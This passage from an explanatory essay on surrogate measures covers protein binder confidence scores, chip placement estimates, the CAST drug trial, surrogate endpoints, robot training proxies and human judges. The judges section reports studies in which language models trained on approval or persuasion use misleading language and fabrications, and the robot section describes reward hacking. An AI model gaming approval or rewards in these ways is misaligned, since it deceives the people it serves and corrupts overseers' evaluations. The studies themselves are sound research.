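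Within a target, the confidence score helped predict which designs would bind. Shanehsazzadeh measured this by average precision, which takes the share of designs that bound among those ranked at or above each binder and averages those shares. The confidence score reached 0.52, whereas a random order would have averaged 0.31. Across the three main sets of campaigns, 49 per cent of the top-ranked designs bound, compared with 28 per cent of all designs. The score would probably have done better on unselected candidates, because Claude had already used the same predictors to discard the worst ones. Seven other predictors not used in the ranking reached 0.57 on the same designs, which fits the idea that a measure loses information when a search selects on it.

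The score was much less useful for predicting which targets would fail. Only 4 of the 210 designs against the three least successful targets bound, yet the median scores for those targets were between 0.68 and 0.70. For VEGF-A, a growth factor, 54 of 90 designs bound, but the median score was only slightly higher, at 0.72. Among the designs that bound, higher scores were only weakly correlated with tighter binding (rank correlation 0.16).

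Experiments have errors too. The two laboratories used different methods and agreed on 89 per cent of the 1,235 designs that both measured. A sixteenth target clumped during testing, so neither laboratory could get a usable result for it.

Confidence did far worse in a study of proteins that bind rare-earth metals. In *Confident and Wrong*, LoPrete and Jeremić (2026) redesigned the natural protein lanmodulin in three ways to separate terbium from dysprosium. For one set of designs, they worked out binding sites by hand, generated about 10,000 proteins, and used structural confidence to help choose 93. For another, they used a model trained on binding measurements of about 2,500 proteins. The confidence-selected set had higher confidence scores, but only 15 of its 90 usable designs bound terbium, compared with 80 of 96 in the set designed with the binding model.

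This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of confidence, because the two sets also came from different generators and only one method had access to binding data. LoPrete and Jeremić work for the company that built the winning model. Their comparisons within each set are better evidence, because they hold the design method fixed. A combined confidence score separated binders from non-binders well in the set designed with the binding model but was close to chance in the other two. The binding model's predictions did well in all three sets.

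A predictor can get a protein's shape right but give little information about whether it binds. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* examined failed binders for the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold2 predicted their individual shapes with high confidence, and their scores did not differ substantially from those of a control set of working binders. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* suggests how designs can pass the usual checks and still fail. One generator overused alanine, a small amino acid, which probably left the contact surface loosely packed.

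Laboratory results can also help designers use confidence scores better. *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026) collected 5,227 designs that laboratories had labelled as binding or not, and used them to set cut-offs for several scores. This calibration brings the expensive computation (R) closer to the real goal (G), but only for targets and design methods that resemble those in the collection.

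### Chip placement

A chip designer has to decide where to put large blocks, called macros, and up to millions of small logic cells. Good placement lets signals arrive on time and keeps power use low. Computing the final timing means routing every wire, which takes hours, so most placement programs minimise an estimate of wire length. For each set of connected points, the program finds the smallest rectangle that contains them all and adds its width to its height. Three points at (0, 0), (3, 1) and (2, 4) fit in a rectangle 3 wide and 4 high, so the estimate is 7.

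In *PPAPlace*, Chen and Han (2026) tested how well this estimate predicts final timing. They varied the settings of one placement program to get 20 placements of each of ten circuits, then ran every placement through the full design process. They measured timing by worst negative slack, the largest amount by which any signal misses its deadline.

| Stage at which the score is available | Average rank correlation with final timing | Hours per placement |
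|---|---|---|
| Wire-length estimate | −0.03 | under 0.01 |
| Timing estimate before clock wiring | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Timing after clock wiring | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Timing after a coarse plan of wire routes | 0.86 | 0.20 |
| Timing after detailed routing | 1 (by definition) | 3.7 |

The wire-length correlation was negative on five of the ten circuits, so even a surrogate that reproduced the wire-length estimate perfectly would have been useless for choosing among these placements. Earlier researchers had trained surrogates on the timing estimate made before clock wiring, but that estimate did little better. A coarse plan of the wire routes takes only 0.12 hours more than the timing estimate and ranks placements nearly as well as the full process.

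The choice of reference also mattered when Chen and Han optimised placements. On five test circuits, a program that minimises wire length produced the shortest estimated wires of the earlier methods, but its worst timing shortfall was on average 61 per cent larger than the standard placer's. Chen and Han then trained a surrogate on timing after the coarse routing plan and used its gradients to move the blocks and cells. With this method, the worst shortfall was 22 per cent smaller than the standard placer's and the total shortfall was 51 per cent smaller.

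All 20 placements of each circuit came from one competent program, so wire length may still distinguish a sensible placement from a terrible one. The narrow range of placements also matters in *EGGPlacer* (2026), which compared variants of a single placer. The estimated wire length of the macros had a rank correlation of −0.474 with the wire length after routing, so the estimate tended to rank placements in the wrong order even for wire length. An estimate that also included the small cells was more informative.

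*See it to Place it* (2026) defends optimising wire length on the grounds that final timing and power depend on many later steps, so scoring a placement by them would also measure the quality of the routing and other tools. Many public benchmarks also lack the data needed to analyse timing and power. These are good reasons to compare placement algorithms by wire length, but a company that wants a fast chip still needs the final timing and power scores.

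Chen and Han's results give much less information about power, which varied by less than 2 per cent between placements of the same circuit. Their final timing figures also come from a program, not a manufactured chip. They measured how much the early and late computations disagree, but the error of the late computation remains unknown.

### The CAST drug trial

Doctors in the 1980s knew that people who had premature heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppressed these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs also prevented deaths. In the terms used for design, the number of premature beats was R and survival was G.

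The trial's design favoured the drugs. According to the *Preliminary report* (1989), the researchers first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. They then randomised only the 1,727 whose premature beats the drugs had suppressed, giving some the drug and others a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide died (7.7 per cent), compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0 per cent). The researchers stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the two drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

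The drugs had improved R in every patient who entered this comparison, so the failure can't be due to poor suppression. A simple equation separates the possible routes:

change in G = b × (change in R) + d

Here b is how much the goal changes when only R changes, and d is the intervention's effect on the goal through routes that bypass R. In CAST, deaths rose by 4.7 per 100 patients. Unless suppressing the beats was itself harmful, the drugs' other effects must have caused at least that many extra deaths, though the trial did not establish how.

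Observing patients gives no estimate of d, and can give a misleading estimate of b. Suppose a badly scarred heart causes both premature beats and sudden death. The beats will then predict death, but a drug that removes the beats but leaves the scar won't prevent the deaths. Patients whose premature beats were easy to suppress with drugs had about 40 per cent fewer deaths from arrhythmia than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. A doctor who compared these two groups could have concluded that suppression saves lives, when easy suppression was probably just a sign of a healthier heart.

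An experiment's result also applies only to a limited range of cases. The CAST trial included only people who had had heart attacks. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the trial's result to patients with quite different heart conditions.

### Correlation across patients and across trials

Medical researchers now distinguish two kinds of evidence for a stand-in, called individual-level and trial-level surrogacy (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022, *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis*). Individual-level surrogacy means that patients who do well on the stand-in also do well on the final outcome. Trial-level surrogacy means that treatments that improve the stand-in more also improve the final outcome more. Testing trial-level surrogacy requires several randomised trials, each of which provides an estimate of the treatment's effect on the stand-in and another of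 its effect on the final outcome.

When breast cancer patients take drugs before surgery, some have no tumour left by the time of the operation. Across 12 trials with 11,955 patients, those with no tumour left relapsed or died at less than half the rate of the others. But a treatment's effect on how often tumours disappeared explained only 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on relapse or death. For another stand-in, survival without the disease returning, the figure was 85 per cent in trials of a drug therapy for one type of breast cancer.

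Buyse and colleagues give three reasons why the two levels can differ. A treatment may affect the real outcome directly, as in CAST, and a shared cause may produce the correlation across patients. Doctors may also react to the stand-in. If they give stronger treatment after surgery to patients who still have a tumour, those patients may catch up, which would erase the initial treatment's advantage.

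Even good trial-level evidence can go out of date. In advanced bowel cancer, the time until the tumour grew was once an excellent stand-in for survival, explaining 98 per cent of the variation across 10 trials. In a later analysis of 22 trials, it explained only 46 per cent. Better treatments had become available for patients whose tumours grew, so delaying growth had less effect on how long they lived.

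An engineer who scores a hundred existing cars with both the simulation and a road test gets evidence like the individual-level kind. To get evidence like the trial-level kind, the engineer would have to change cars in ways that reduce their simulated drag, then measure whether their drag on the road falls by a similar amount. This second kind takes more work to collect, but it is more relevant to an optimiser because an optimiser proposes changes.

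Regulators often have to decide without evidence that a surrogate endpoint predicts the real outcome. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* describes a widely accepted ranking of such evidence, with trial-level evidence first, patient-level association second and biological plausibility third. But *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment* examined a selection of British cancer appraisals and found a reported measure of association for only 6 of 37 surrogate endpoints.

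*Surrogate endpoints in trials* reports that trials that use a stand-in as their main outcome overestimate benefits by more than 40 per cent. It also describes rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that regulators approved because it lowered blood sugar. Later research found no reduction in cardiovascular risk and more hospital admissions for heart failure.

One disappointing trial doesn't prove a stand-in invalid, however. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated cancer-screening trials in which the number of cancers found at an advanced stage was a valid stand-in for deaths. Averaged over the scenarios, trials had a 76 per cent chance of detecting an effect on the stand-in but only a 37 per cent chance of detecting one on deaths. Many trials would therefore show a benefit on the stand-in alone, because deaths are rarer. CAST was different because it found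 a clear increase in deaths.

### Whether improvements keep matching

Even trial-level evidence comes from past interventions, and may not hold as an optimiser keeps improving the stand-in. *Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a 2026 talk, argues for examining whether improvements in the stand-in still produce matching improvements in the target as optimisation continues, rather than whether the two are correlated. The talk compares this to the Watt governor, a device that adjusts an engine's steam supply to match demand. Optimisation is useful for as long as its feedback keeps the two improvements matched.

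Suppose a team improves a design over three rounds. R rises by 10 each time, while G rises by 8, then by 3, then falls by 2. Across the four designs, including the starting one, the correlation between R and G is still high, at 0.80, even though G fell in the last round while R rose. A fourth round would probably lower G further.

Trust-region methods check how well the surrogate matches the reference by dividing the actual improvement in R by the predicted improvement after every step. The same check on the reference would divide the improvement in G by the improvement in R. This requires a real-world measurement at each step, which the search is meant to avoid. A team can still do it occasionally, for example by building and measuring the first design, one from halfway through the search and the final one.

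Laidlaw and colleagues derived a bound that uses a correlation measured under an old policy to give a guarantee for a new one, provided the new policy stays close enough to the old. Correlation therefore gives some protection for small changes in policy, and the talk overstates the case if it means that correlation has no use. A team that wants to make larger changes has to check whether improvements in the expensive computation still match improvements in the real goal.

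### A humanoid robot with several proxies

The reference is usually more than one number. Developers who train a robot also use tests to decide when to make training harder, when a skill is ready and how robust the result is. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Bora (2026) argues that each of these tests is a proxy and can fail in the same way as the reward. The evidence is one training run of a simulated humanoid on a laptop.

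Some of the failures did involve the reward. Bora removed a penalty on twisting the waist, and the robot then kept its waist at the 45-degree limit all the time. It earned a higher reward and fell less often than it did under the later, corrected policy, so the problem did not show up in the training statistics.

Another failure came from a curriculum gate, a rule that makes a task harder once the robot does well enough. The robot had to copy a motion in which it lifts one leg. The gate averaged the error over all the joints and the whole motion, and raised the difficulty if the average was below 0.25 radians. The lifting hip missed its target by about 1.03 radians (59 degrees). With ten joints and a miss lasting 30 per cent of the motion, this adds only about 0.03 radians (1.03 × 0.3 / 10) to the average. The gate raised the difficulty at all seven checks while the robot kept both feet on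 the ground. Bora recommends using the largest error of any moving joint and checking directly that the foot has left the ground.

The evaluation was wrong for a different reason. In a test of balance, all the simulated robots had restarted together, so each push reached every robot at the same point in its stride. 88 per cent fell after a sideways push of 0.5 metres per second, but only 50 per cent fell after a push of 2.0 metres per second from the same side. Simulating more robots would not have corrected this error. When Bora randomised the timing, 3 per cent of walking robots fell after the weaker push and 47 per cent after the stronger one.

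The leg-lift motion was also faulty. It put the robot's centre of mass 0.21 metres to the side of the supporting foot, so no robot could have held the pose. Seven changes to the rewards, the starting conditions and the exploration failed to produce a lift, because the error was in the motion the robot was supposed to copy.

The balance test went wrong without any optimisation, so optimising a proxy less isn't always enough to make it trustworthy. Bora's study gives examples from one author and one training run, and doesn't estimate how common these failures are. The corrected tests also run in simulation, so they could miss differences between the simulated robot and a real one.

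### Human judges

When people judge a language model's answers, training can raise their approval, R, without making the answers truer or more useful, much as the drugs tested in CAST suppressed premature heartbeats without saving lives.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after training on approval. After training, more than 80 per cent of its answers received the top rating, an increase of 48 per cent. On one benchmark, Marketplace, four kinds of misleading language also became substantially more common: empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims, and true statements chosen to give a false impression. The experiment is good evidence that approval and misleading language can rise together, but weaker evidence about correctness, because it counted styles of language rather than wrong answers.

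*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) shows the mechanism more directly, in models rewarded only for shifting people's beliefs. Misaligned behaviour increased substantially, apparently because the reward favoured whatever shifted beliefs most, whether honest or not. Some fabrications were deceptive and others were ordinary mistakes. This is an extreme version of training on approval, since the reward did not depend on being right. The harm was partly avoidable. Guidance on which strategies to use, a stronger starting model and a reward that depended partly on how the model persuaded people could together improve both its conduct and its persuasiveness.

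A common reply is that judges do badly because they work alone and in a hurry. Developers can give them more time, search tools, or a second model that points out mistakes. Christiano's amplification takes this furthest by having a person answer each hard question with the help of many copies of a model.

Some evidence suggests that simple assistance could help. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) analysed conversations in which people or language models argued for assigned answers. Persuaders made false statements in 51 per cent of the conversations with language models and 49 per cent of those with people. They misled without also saying something false in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. A judge able to check each factual claim could therefore have found a false one in nearly every misleading conversation. But these persuaders had not trained against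 a fact-checker, and such training would favour statements that are true but misleading. These are harder to identify, and the study's raters often disagreed about which statements were misleading.

Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and a judge approves 90 per cent of the right ones and 60 per cent of the wrong ones. Then 60 per cent of approved answers are right. If assistance cuts the judge's approval of wrong answers to 20 per cent, that share rises to 82 per cent. If training then teaches the model to make only the kinds of mistakes that the assisted judge misses, so that the judge approves 90 per cent of wrong answers, the share falls to 50 per cent.

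The reply therefore depends on how hard those remaining mistakes are to find. Ma and Zhao's result for surrogates also applies to judges, so assistance that makes overrated answers ten times rarer would let a search compare about ten times as many candidates at the same risk. The benefit will be smaller if the assistant shares the blind spots of the model in training. Running a program or looking up a source is safer in this respect, because the result doesn't depend on either model's judgement.

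### Dividing a fixed budget

A team with limited money can make the surrogate match the reference computation more closely, or test some designs in the real world. The better choice depends mainly on whether the surrogate's error in predicting the computation is larger than the computation's error in predicting real-world results.

The earlier example has 100 candidates whose true scores G have a variance of 1. Here the surrogate and reference errors are independent and normal, and the surrogate error has a variance of 1. The table gives the average G of the final design for two sizes of reference error, assuming a real-world test measures G exactly. The highest G among the 100 candidates averages 2.51.

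| Use of the budget | Reference error with variance 1 | Reference error with variance 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Build the surrogate's favourite | 1.45 | 1.73 |
| Perfect the surrogate, then build its favourite | 1.77 | 2.39 |
| Test the surrogate's top 2 and keep the better | 1.81 | 2.03 |
| Test the surrogate's top 10 and keep the best | 2.3 | 2.4 |

A perfect surrogate is worth slightly less than two real tests if the two errors are equally large, and about ten if the reference is much more accurate. A car company with a well-tested flow simulation may reasonably spend most of its budget on the surrogate, while a protein designer who relies on confidence scores should send more candidates to the laboratory.

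A team that doesn't know the size of the reference error needs to run some tests to estimate it, and small samples give only a rough estimate. If 20 designs show a correlation of 0.5 between R and G, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77. With 100 designs, it runs from 0.34 to 0.63. As with Flynn's samples for estimating regret, the tests should include some designs that R ranks lower as well as the designs the search selects.

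A team can also train the surrogate directly on real measurements, as LoPrete and Jeremić did with their 2,500 proteins. The surrogate then learns to predict the goal, or something close to it, and avoids the reference computation's errors. This works best when each measurement is fairly quick and the team will design many similar things.

A reference between these options is better. Chen and Han found that a surrogate trained on timing after detailed routing ranked placements only slightly better than one trained on timing after the coarse routing plan, with rank agreement of 0.34 against 0.31. A thousand hours of computing would produce about 270 labels of the first kind or 5,000 of the second, so the coarse plan is probably the better use of that time. A surrogate trained on the timing estimate before clock wiring reached an agreement of only 0.13, so saving 0.12 hours per label would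 not have been worthwhile.

Sometimes the main difficulty in testing against the goal is the time it takes. In the breast cancer trials that Buyse and colleagues analysed, it took about 6 years for 20 per cent of patients to relapse or die, and about 13 years for 20 per cent to die. Using the earlier outcome could halve the length of a trial. A regulator can approve a drug based on the stand-in and require the trial to continue until the final outcome is known, as the US Food and Drug Administration does when it grants accelerated approval. Patients then get good drugs years earlier, but some will also take drugs that later turn out not to help.
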